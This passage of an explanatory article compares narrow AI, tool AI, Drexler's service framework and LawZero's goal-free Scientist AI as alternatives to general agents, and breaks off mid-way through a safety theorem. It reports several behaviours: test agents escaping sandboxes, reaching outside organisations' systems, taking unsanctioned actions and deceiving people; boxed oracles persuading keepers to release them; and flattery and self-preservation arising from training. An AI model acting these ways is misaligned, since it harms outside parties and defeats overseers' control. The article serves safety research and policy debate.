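# Narrow AI and safe-by-design AI as alternatives to general AI agents

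## What is being proposed and the distinctions it depends on

Narrow AI and safe-by-design AI are alternatives to general AI agents, the systems that now lead AI development. General AI can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, including ones it wasn't built for, and an agent chooses and takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. A narrow or specialised system does one task or family of tasks, such as forecasting the weather. The makers of a safe-by-design system expect it to be safe because of how they built it, and can give reasons that outsiders can examine before anyone uses the system. The two main safe-by-design approaches are a general predictor with no goals and a system whose safety can be proved mathematically.

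People who favour narrow or safe-by-design AI want to hold off on building AI that is at once general, autonomous and more capable than people. They say society can get most of the medical, scientific and productivity benefits it hopes for from AI without such systems. If general agents are the only way to get those benefits, their dangers are a reason to build them carefully and perhaps slowly. But if there is another way, someone has to justify taking the risk at all.

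### Generality, autonomy and capability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes three properties that discussions of "advanced AI" usually conflate: autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence (called capability here) is competence at cognitive tasks. Familiar systems have these properties to very different degrees. Aguirre reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that match or exceed the best people on all three together. Superintelligence would far exceed the best people at nearly everything.

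| System | Generality | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes | Very low | Very low: it returns a structure and stops | Far above any person at this one task |
| Self-driving car | Low: driving only | High: it acts for a whole journey without asking | At least an ordinary driver's, in the areas where it operates |
| Question-answering chatbot | High | Low: a person decides what to do with each answer | Expert in many subjects, though unevenly |
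| Coding agent of 2026 | High: mainly software, but the underlying model handles much else | High: it can work for hours alone | Expert in much of software work |

A chatbot and a coding agent may well run on the same model. They differ in what the developer has connected the model to and how long it runs before a person checks on it. In one group of cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in September 2026, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns.

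Generality also makes a system harder to predict. A chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but, as Aguirre points out, it will only play chess. People can therefore foresee its scope and behaviour, though not its results. With a general system, the scope, behaviour and results are all hard to foresee. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model had abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted.

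### Agency, and where goals come from

Autonomy is the vaguest of these words, and the case for AI without goals depends on separating its components. LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build such a system, which it calls the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences.

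Goal-directedness is the most difficult of these distinctions. Fornasiere and colleagues define it as the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because its calculations rank winning above losing. A classifier, which sorts items into categories, lacks it if training only fits its probabilities to the observed data. Putting double weight on one category for no reason in the data would give the classifier a preference, though a very small one.

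Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three (intelligence, goals or affordances) removes much of the danger. In their view, a highly intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for any particular end. The first claim is slightly overstated, because a system that only answers questions still affects whoever reads the answers, and they themselves discuss forecasts that alter the outcome being forecast.

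Generality is not part of this account of agency, and goals are not part of the definition of narrow AI, so a system can be narrow, lack goals, or both. A chess engine is narrow but has a goal, while LawZero's predictor would have no goal and could take questions about anything. The argument that specialised systems are too limited to be useful therefore does not apply to the predictor, and the argument that goals re-emerge in general models has little bearing on AlphaFold.

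*Tool AI* helps people while staying under their control and does not pursue goals by itself; it may be narrow or general. (Aguirre uses the term more loosely and counts "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as tools.) An *oracle* only answers questions, and a *predictor* only outputs the probability that a statement is true. A *scaffold* is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and can turn the model's answers into actions.

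These categories are hard to apply because a scaffold can turn a predictor into part of an agent. Suppose a short program lists a hundred possible actions and uses a predictor to estimate the probability that each would bring about a certain result. The program performs the action with the highest probability, then starts again. Together, the program and predictor are an agent, even though the predictor outputs only probabilities.

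A model can also end up with goals that its developers did not write into it. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces these unintended goals to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate human writing, and in doing so picks up the goals the writers were pursuing. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the results of its actions, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and after training the model behaves as if it were still being rewarded. If the reward is human approval, the model can earn it through flattery as well as honest work. Training may also favour some intermediate aims that nobody asked for, such as staying in operation or gaining control over the surroundings, because they help with almost any task. Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, and LawZero's design rests on them, since it rules out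 rewarding the predictor for the effects of its predictions.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can any longer stop or correct them. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing weapons with it. Concentration of power would occur if a handful of companies or governments owned the systems that did most of the world's work, and so no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Aguirre argues that many of the risks would remain even if alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, were fully solved, because an obedient superintelligence would still carry out the wishes of whoever controlled it.

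Each alternative is meant primarily to prevent loss of control. Specialised systems are too narrow to plan across many domains, and a predictor would have no goal to plan for. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system or its output meets a stated specification, would rule out any behaviour the specification forbids.

These proposals offer less protection against misuse. Specialisation limits what any single system can give a criminal, but a specialised model of viruses might be the one a criminal wants. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that people could misuse the Scientist AI. They would restrict access to it, bar questions about how an expert would act in the user's position, and have another copy of the system filter out queries whose answers would probably cause harm. A proof protects only against misuse that its specification describes.

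Among these proposals, concentration of power is mainly Aguirre's concern. Aguirre hopes that tools will make experts and institutions more effective, whereas general agents would replace them. The essay also proposes public and non-profit development so that the gains spread. A predictor's architecture or a safety proof does not determine who owns the system.

### The argument since 2012

One old answer to the control problem is an oracle, a very intelligent machine that is confined and can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012 and thought an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still dangerous.

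In May of that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a review of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that held that anyone building a superhuman AI must first give it the right goals. Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked a class of software. Google Maps, for example, searches for the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A far more powerful program could work in the same way, calculating which action would score highest on some measure and reporting that action along with its reasoning and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action, a dangerous step that, on this view, developers could leave out.

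Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied the next month that route-finding is a misleading model because a traveller can judge a route at a glance. A plan to cure a disease would have more consequences than anyone could read through, and a program able to pick out the ones worth reporting would already need a good model of what people care about. Other objections were that changing "display the plan" to "execute the plan" may take one line of code, and that giving an answer is itself an act. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that breaks it, so a system that searches for answers likely to prove correct might settle on one that makes itself true. Defenders of tools responded that a program would not do this unless somebody built it to, since it can work out the answer without giving weight to the answer's effect on the reader. The debate was never fully settled.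 LawZero's training method is largely an attempt to make the defenders' reply hold for a learned model, where nobody writes the calculation by hand.

By 2018 the debate had shifted towards incentives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes the engineer Eric Drexler's view that a superhuman intelligence need not be an agent. AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process outperformed people, without containing a goal-driven planner. The review contrasts this with the worry of Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen that competing organisations would be too tempted to give their tools more general powers. Everitt, Lea and Hutter themselves suggest that a system made entirely of specialised tools might acquire the properties of an agent.

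For some years the question was fairly academic, because general language models worked mostly as assistants. This was partly by design, but Aguirre thinks it was largely because the models were not competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. Around 2025, companies began to pursue autonomous agents seriously. Aguirre's essay, published in March 2025, and LawZero's overview, published a year later, both respond to that change.

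Reports then emerged in the summer of 2026 that agents under test had entered other organisations' computer systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, then added a fourth incident in September. Its testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in 10 of which agents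 took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic and AISI both ran their tests with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off.

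Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September it revised that view and identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign of goals beyond the task. AISI likewise reports that nobody instructed the agent to deceive people and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the exercise. So an assigned goal, sufficient ability and an open connection were enough to cause trouble without any hidden goal.

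Both camps can cite this behaviour as evidence. Bengio thinks systems trained to seek goals should be expected to behave roughly this way, and he expects the behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow. But Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and found no definitive one, and biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. The company also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. In one simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved in these ways about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a bad rate.

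Advocates of specialised systems would build many narrow programs, each excellent at one job, instead of a superhuman general agent. LawZero would build a powerful general predictor without goals, which people could consult and use to check the actions of agents they do not trust. Proponents of formal verification would rely on a powerful system only where a proof shows that the system or its output meets a specification people can read. Those who would continue building general agents expect them to outcompete tools, and think effort should go into making agents safe.

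## The case for specialised systems

People who want to rely on specialised systems make two different proposals. Aguirre is the main advocate of the first, which is to use tools for now and leave superhuman general agents until someone can show that they are safe. The second, which Drexler worked out at length, is to connect enough limited systems that together they can do whatever a general agent could, so that nobody needs the agent. The proposals are compatible, and Aguirre borrows from Drexler. But the first makes sense only if tools are useful enough to settle for, and the second only if the individual systems can stay limited while the whole becomes general.

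### Waiting

Aguirre sets out what to build instead of general agents in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. The argument has three premises:

1. Loss of control becomes a serious danger where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet in one system.
2. People can keep control of systems that have only one or two of these properties, though with two it takes a lot of work.
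3. Those systems can give people almost everything they want from AI.

If all of this is true, building the full combination adds a large risk in return for a small gain.

The first premise rests on the idea that people keep some advantage over a system that lacks one of the properties. Aguirre gives three examples of the least worrying systems. An auction-bidding bot acts alone, but it knows only about auctions and isn't especially clever. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players but can do nothing else. A small language model can discuss any subject, but not very well and only when someone asks. Combining two of the properties makes a system more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre accepts that tools can also do harm. The essay compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, since both can kill their owner but the chainsaw doesn't move on its own.

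Keeping the three properties separate takes deliberate effort. Aguirre admits in a footnote that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The proposed remedies are training that limits a model's ability to plan, and oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Later events support the footnote, since companies made coding agents largely by giving chatbot models a scaffold and more training. A model that is general, capable and passive may therefore not stay passive for long.

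Even so, the essay would allow a lot of powerful AI. Developers could build superhuman narrow systems, highly capable oracles, and general systems that match people without exceeding them. They could also combine narrow and general abilities. In Aguirre's example, a developer uses half of a fixed computing budget to train a general model and the other half to make that model extremely good at a narrow range of tasks. The result would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general intelligence. The general intelligence matters because purely narrow systems tend to fail on unusual cases. Even for a task as seemingly narrow as driving, a system needs broad knowledge of the world to handle unexpected situations on the road.

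The safety of a system that combines near-human general ability with a superhuman speciality must depend on the speciality. Such a system seems manageable if it excels at predicting protein shapes, but would be alarming if it excelled at breaking into computers, even though both fit the same description.

Aguirre argues that cases like this call for strict control, with people closely involved and making the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, he says its developers must guarantee limits on its actions. They must state the probability that it will exceed those limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines.

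Aguirre argues that people would lose little by forgoing general AI agents, pointing out that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow and need relatively little computing. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Society has also barely begun to use the general models it already has. The essay quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size, refined but not enlarged, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. The world also already has experts, such as nuclear physicists, and Aguirre thinks they need better tools.

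This evidence is suggestive at best. AlphaFold shows only that one hard problem had a cheap specialised solution, and Webb's figure is an educated guess. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer with AI tools, and that this is a real drawback.

The argument for waiting is that a society that waits unnecessarily gets the benefits of general agents late, whereas one that rushes to build unsafe agents may never get the chance to correct its mistake. This would be hard to dispute if a society could simply choose to wait, but the argument assumes that nobody else builds the agents in the meantime and that people can live safely with the tools while they wait. For the first assumption, Aguirre relies on limits on computing and international agreement.

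On whether people can live with the tools, Aguirre says only "a clear...maybe". He thinks they are probably manageable as long as they remain about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025, when the essay came out. Leading models are now far more powerful, so anyone who accepts his reasoning today has to ask developers to go back to weaker systems or make a new case that the stronger ones are manageable. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a later interview from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit he runs, Aguirre pairs purpose-built tools with legal liability, limits on access and external guardrails, which are checks that block harmful outputs or actions.

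Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the same institute, argues for tool AI on much the same grounds. He says controllable systems can deliver the science and medicine people hope for, while nobody wins a race to build an uncontrollable one. Tegmark is stricter about what control requires, and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to general AI that people can control. Aguirre also cites this line of work as a way to bring the probability of failure close to zero.

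The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, published *AI Pathways* in August 2025. In it, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers describe a Tool AI future that runs to 2035. Its AI systems are advanced, controllable and often narrow, and they speed up progress without replacing human judgement. In this scenario, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Petrini and Erkers turned the scenario's key milestones into public forecasting questions, open until 2030, so that people can stake their reputations on predicting whether the world is heading that way.

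Poverty remains a problem in the scenario, even with the funds. Erkers also discusses a trade-off between safety and speed in the Future of Life Institute interview *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025).

Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed for the Foresight Institute's project preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. The project lists 13 contributors to this scenario, a small and hand-picked group that includes Aguirre and staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When the institute launched the project on an online forum, one reader found the result surprising, because only one of 39 people in the reader's own poll there had voted to ban AI agents. A co-author of the scenario replied that the experts saw tool AI as mostly an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to a permanent one.

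In that reply, the institute also says that waiting would give society time to absorb the tools and set up institutions that could handle general AI better than today's can. Society might then go ahead. Aguirre would go ahead once someone can guarantee that the result is safe and beneficial, and Tegmark's standard would require that guarantee to be a proof. These conditions could easily be met at different times. For example, a convincing proof might arrive while governments were still unprepared. Aguirre proposes using the interval for a public programme on the scale of Apollo to develop secure hardware, formal verification methods and software without exploitable flaws. But the essay sets no date for going ahead, and a sufficiently cautious judge might never find that anyone had met its standard.

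### Combining

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what AI systems do, whereas earlier writers had mostly started from the goals a superintelligent machine would have. AI systems provide services, such as translation, speech recognition and search. Each service performs a defined task with limited computing and time, returns a result and stops. Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" are a range of services wide enough to cover any task people want done, including developing new services. In a talk the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), Drexler said that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

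Drexler argues that an AI system can have broad knowledge and still perform only a narrow task. His example is translation, which takes in text and produces text. A translator does better work if it knows psychology, history and chemistry, and a superhuman one might know all of them extremely well. But if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, training should remove any computation that doesn't contribute to the translation.

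AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research too. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Each improvement in the tools could speed up work on the next without any system rewriting itself. Drexler keeps development separate from use, so that a finished translation system contains no tools for building AI, and its developers can test a fixed product before they release it.

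Drexler discusses biomedical research as a case, and an imaginary vaccine project shows how the pieces might fit.

| Service | What it receives | What it returns before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | The virus's genome and a day to work | Findings on immunity to this virus and its relatives |
| Structure prediction | Sequences of the surface proteins | Their likely shapes |
| Candidate design | The shapes and a limit of 200 designs | A ranked list of protein fragments to try |
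| Risk review | The ranked list | Likely side effects, with reasons to drop some candidates |
| Laboratory planning | The shortlist, the equipment and a budget | An order of experiments |
| Trial design | Results from animals and the legal rules | Several trial plans, with sizes and costs |

A coordinating service passes results along, and scientists decide which candidates go forward and which trial to run. If no existing service can predict whether a candidate will survive storage at room temperature, they ask a development service to build one. It gathers data, trains and tests a model, hands it over and stops. Nobody ever gives a machine the goal of ending the epidemic, so nobody has to define human welfare in terms a machine could safely maximise. The same chain of services could help someone design a worse virus, and Drexler accepts that services could empower bad actors.

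Suppose the chosen candidate fails in animals. The target may have been wrong, the candidate may have broken down in the syringe, or the laboratory may have used a bad test. Finding the cause requires understanding how all the steps affect one another, but each service in the table handles only its own step. Most of the intelligence then seems to end up in the coordinator, which begins to look like a general agent.

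Drexler replies that coordination is one more service, with its own limited job. Organisations already have superhuman abilities, since they divide knowledge and work among people who each understand a part. No single engineer could design and build an airliner. This is a good reply, but it overlooks that these people are general intelligences, who notice when a problem has crossed into someone else's department. An organisation of true specialists might not work.

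Specialised systems are also at a disadvantage on long projects. An agent that has spent thirty hours on a problem can keep track of what it tried and why, while a chain of services that stop after each step has to pass all of that along, and waiting for people to approve each step slows the work. Drexler answers that planning and design break down into subtasks that don't need an agent, and that people need to choose only at the strategic points, where quality matters more than speed. Because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, Drexler expected competition to give organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The forecast has held up in part. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, but people still mostly decide which projects the agents work on.

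The hardest objection is that a system may act like an agent even if nobody designed any of its components to do so. Suppose the developers of the vaccine project train the coordinator on how quickly candidates reach a trial. It might learn to prefer whichever risk reviewer passes the most candidates, and to request more computing than it needs. The project as a whole would then push towards trials in a way that no scientist chose. Drexler argues that a system of many services is structurally different from a single agent with a single goal, and that separate systems can check one another because collusion among them is fragile and easy to disrupt. But Drexler accepts that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, which leaves a large gap in the argument for safety.

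Early readers had similar reservations. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, saw merit in Drexler's ideas but thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than his texts often suggest. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought that AI services could be safer and easier to control, but that misuse remained a concern.

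Part of the dispute is about terminology. Drexler counts the development of stable, task-focused agents as a service, so a single-task coding agent fits the framework. Drexler mainly objects to open-ended agents that modify themselves. Drexler has since applied the framework to large language models as well, treating general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services. This makes the proposal more realistic but weaker as a guarantee. The agents that got into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 had been given the limited task of taking tests, and that did not keep them from doing this. Drexler also recommends restricting the information and resources that reach each component, but a restriction of that sort had failed in Anthropic's cases. Such a system therefore has to rely for its safety more on these outer restrictions than on the narrowness of the task.

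### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI provided a test of the idea that many limited workers can do what no single system has done. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

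OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff set groups of agents on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem aimed at proving smoothness, and others received versions aimed at disproving it. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems, and gave them the Euler result. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then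 took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Much of this resembles Drexler's model. The task had a clear end, people assigned it and redirected the work, and different systems handled discovery and formal checking. But the 10,000 agents divided their work in an unusual way. They all ran on the same internal model, which OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and none specialised in vortices or pressure terms. They divided up the places to look, whereas the vaccine project divides up skills. They also seem to have worked mostly on their own. Work on the problem took about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) and 2.7 million messages, or around 48,000 tokens per message.

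The system divided the work among agents that were all general models, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the division of labour and the models each contributed. Finding out would require comparing the system with a few copies of the same model using the same total computing, or with weaker models in the same arrangement. OpenAI does say that a large jump in the model's performance helped prompt the attempt, and it switched the agents to a newer version partway through, which suggests that the model's quality mattered a great deal.

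Besides steering the AI, people contributed earlier mathematical work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows out of infinitely many well-behaved layers. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

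Drexler can fairly count the system as a set of services, since a service is defined by what it does, whatever model it uses. Aguirre could not easily accept it, because in the composite systems he recommends, no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what the components tell one another. Each component of this system was among the most capable general models in existence, and someone reading one message every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about ten months to read them all. That was unnecessary for the theorem, because Lean let a computer check the answer without anyone following how the agents reached it. No such check exists for a vaccine, which has to be tested in slow and expensive trials.

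A leading developer seeking the strongest possible result built its team out of generalists. This is some evidence against the hope that comprehensive services will come from narrow systems, though it doesn't prove that a team of true specialists would have failed.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has also advocated specialised AI. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes as systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. Much like Aguirre, he argues that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter, and that every company and government would have to keep containing it forever. He thinks a series of superhuman systems for particular fields should be easier to control.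 A news report on LexisNexis also quotes him as saying that specialist models, for example for battery storage or new molecules, could pose "virtually no existential risk whatsoever". That claim is too strong, if only because a model that develops molecules could also help develop poisons.

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Suleyman accepted that this meant giving up some capability. Albergotti also saw a business reason for it, because Microsoft's corporate customers would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability.

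The plan was never purely specialised. Two of its three main applications, medicine and clean energy, are specific fields, but the third is a general-purpose personal companion that would help people learn and get things done. The main example in medicine was MAI-DxO, which Suleyman credits with solving 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases. Even this system relies on general language models, which it coordinates to reach a diagnosis.

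Microsoft's work since then has followed the same pattern. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that the superintelligence team is building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. In October 2026 the company announced MAI-Base-2, a general base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *微软AI负责人* (2026) that Suleyman told staff the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The products built on this strategy are more specialised. In November Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced separate models for code, cybersecurity and images. The company reports that its cybersecurity model beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task.

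That is a real commercial argument for specialisation but a weak one for limited autonomy, since Microsoft promises in the same announcement prices that let customers "run agents 24-7". Microsoft hasn't necessarily broken its promise, because an agent can run all night within strict limits, but it no longer advertises the restrictions. Suleyman had warned in 2025 that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. A year later, Microsoft was marketing its coding models by how closely they matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

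## The case for a general predictor without goals

Specialised systems gain safety by giving up breadth, but OpenAI's theorem-proving agents and Microsoft's models suggest that developers find this hard to do. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, the most developed proposal for an AI that is general without being an agent, would keep that breadth. It has had a mathematical safety argument since July 2026.

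### From locked boxes to missing goals

In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed an oracle that began as a finished superintelligence, whose goals might be anything. Confining such a system can fail because people read its answers. A system with goals outside the box can search for answers that persuade its keepers to release it, and the keepers have to outwit it every time. In 2016 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm. This rules out a perfect box for all programs, but a cautious keeper can still refuse to run any program that nobody has managed to analyse.

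Researchers later tried to change the oracle's incentives. Armstrong suggested scoring an oracle only when a device hides its answer from everyone. Since nobody reads the scored answers, the oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) borrows from this tradition of boxed oracles, but proposes to keep the system from forming preferences during training, so that there is never an opponent to contain. The developers then have to show that the system has no goals, rather than that its containment holds. Engineers know how to inspect containment, but nobody knows how to inspect a network of billions of numbers and confirm that it contains no goal, so LawZero's case has to rest on how the training works.

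### Separating what people said from what is true

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and much of it is false. LawZero proposes to address this by rewriting the training data, a process it calls contextualization. Software would turn every source into two kinds of records. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time.

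"Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true. Attributing a statement to its speaker also works for "Red is the best color" and for moral claims. LawZero therefore doesn't have to settle whether moral claims can be true, though it also can't promise that the system will get them right. A character's plea not to be switched off would enter the data as something the character said, which the model has to explain but has no reason to adopt.

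Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, which claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ordinary language model learns to continue text like this. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if someone flooded the internet with "the Earth is flat", every copy would push the model further towards the claim and make the fault harder to correct afterwards. LawZero's data instead puts "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" before the claim, which makes the line a true record of what the FAQ said. The model then has to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth accelerates upward.

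The Predictor judges claims. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a claim deserves after a broad range of possible explanations have been reweighted by how well each accounts for the data. The starting weights, or prior, favour explanations with short descriptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds between a flat and a round Earth start even. A million people then post that the Earth is flat, and all of them would do so whatever its shape. Their posts are equally likely either way, so they give information only about the people who wrote them and leave the odds even. Ten independent measurements then arrive, such as the lengths of shadows in distant cities, and each is 100 times more likely if the Earth is round. The odds in favour of a round Earth are now 10²⁰ to one.

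The Predictor can disregard the posts only because it has inferred that people would write them whether or not the Earth was flat. If they had looked like independent reports from surveyors, it would have been right to raise its probability that the Earth is flat. Each record carries its author, venue and date so that the Predictor can learn which sources are reliable. A skilled forger could still mislead it, and Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has rigged the data.

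Sorting the records also takes judgement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, yet they treat published scientific theories in general as communication acts, and they leave borderline cases to the software's designers. They list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm that meets them. This is a serious gap, because the rest of the argument depends on correctly labelled data.

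### Proposing hidden causes

Most text contains no measurements, so a Predictor trained only on records of what people said might learn to predict only what people say. To prevent this, LawZero adds a second model, the Explainer, which generates a list of statements that might account for each record. If the record says that someone claimed X, the list must include "X is true". For the flat-Earth record, the list must include "the Earth accelerates upward" and might also include "the society's members distrust space agencies". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities to fit the records.

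Bengio and colleagues expect facts to do well against other explanations of what people write, because one fact can explain many records. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that explains the trial data, the textbook and the patients' letters, whereas explaining them by what each author wanted to say requires a separate story for each. They call this an assumption, and the flat Earth is an easy case for it. In a field with few measurements and a fashionable theory, "everyone learned it from the same professor" may explain the literature about as well as "it is true". The Predictor should then give an uncertain answer, which would be justified but not very useful.

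When someone asks a question, the Explainer can also propose several sets of intermediate statements. The Predictor scores them, and the system averages the results. This resembles the step-by-step reasoning of current models, except that every step is a sentence with a probability that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. A mathematician can likewise safely use a proof from a known liar, because checking the steps does not require trusting the author.

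### Training without feedback from the world

The Predictor starts as a random network rather than an existing language model, because it should learn only from contextualized data. Neither the random network nor the posterior at the end of training has coherent goals. The danger is that training might accidentally build a goal into the network before it reaches the posterior.

LawZero's safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. Developers can later add information about those consequences, as ordinary records, to the data for a new training run.

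The rule is so strict that a developer would break it by releasing five saved versions of a Predictor and keeping the one that did best. LawZero therefore could not choose between versions by how well users like them, as companies commonly do with chatbots.

The system does consider consequences at one point, the guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. People define the harm in ordinary language and can audit the code that runs the check. At LawZero's launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) described the same method as a way to block harmful actions by other companies' agents.

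Withholding an answer isn't always safe, since a doctor in an emergency may need one. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to settings where withholding is the cautious choice. The guardrail also relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated the harm of certain answers could get them past it.

### The safety theorem

If training made the Predictor match the posterior exactly, its safety would follow fairly directly, provided that the guardrail works when its estimates are honest. Real training stops before that point and leaves errors. The July 2026 theorem concerns the chance that those errors add up to something dangerous.

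Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit that the designers have set. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, a score for how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior's. Their bound has two factors:

- **R_shell** is a measure of how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. Among randomly initialised networks, it is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any loss band.
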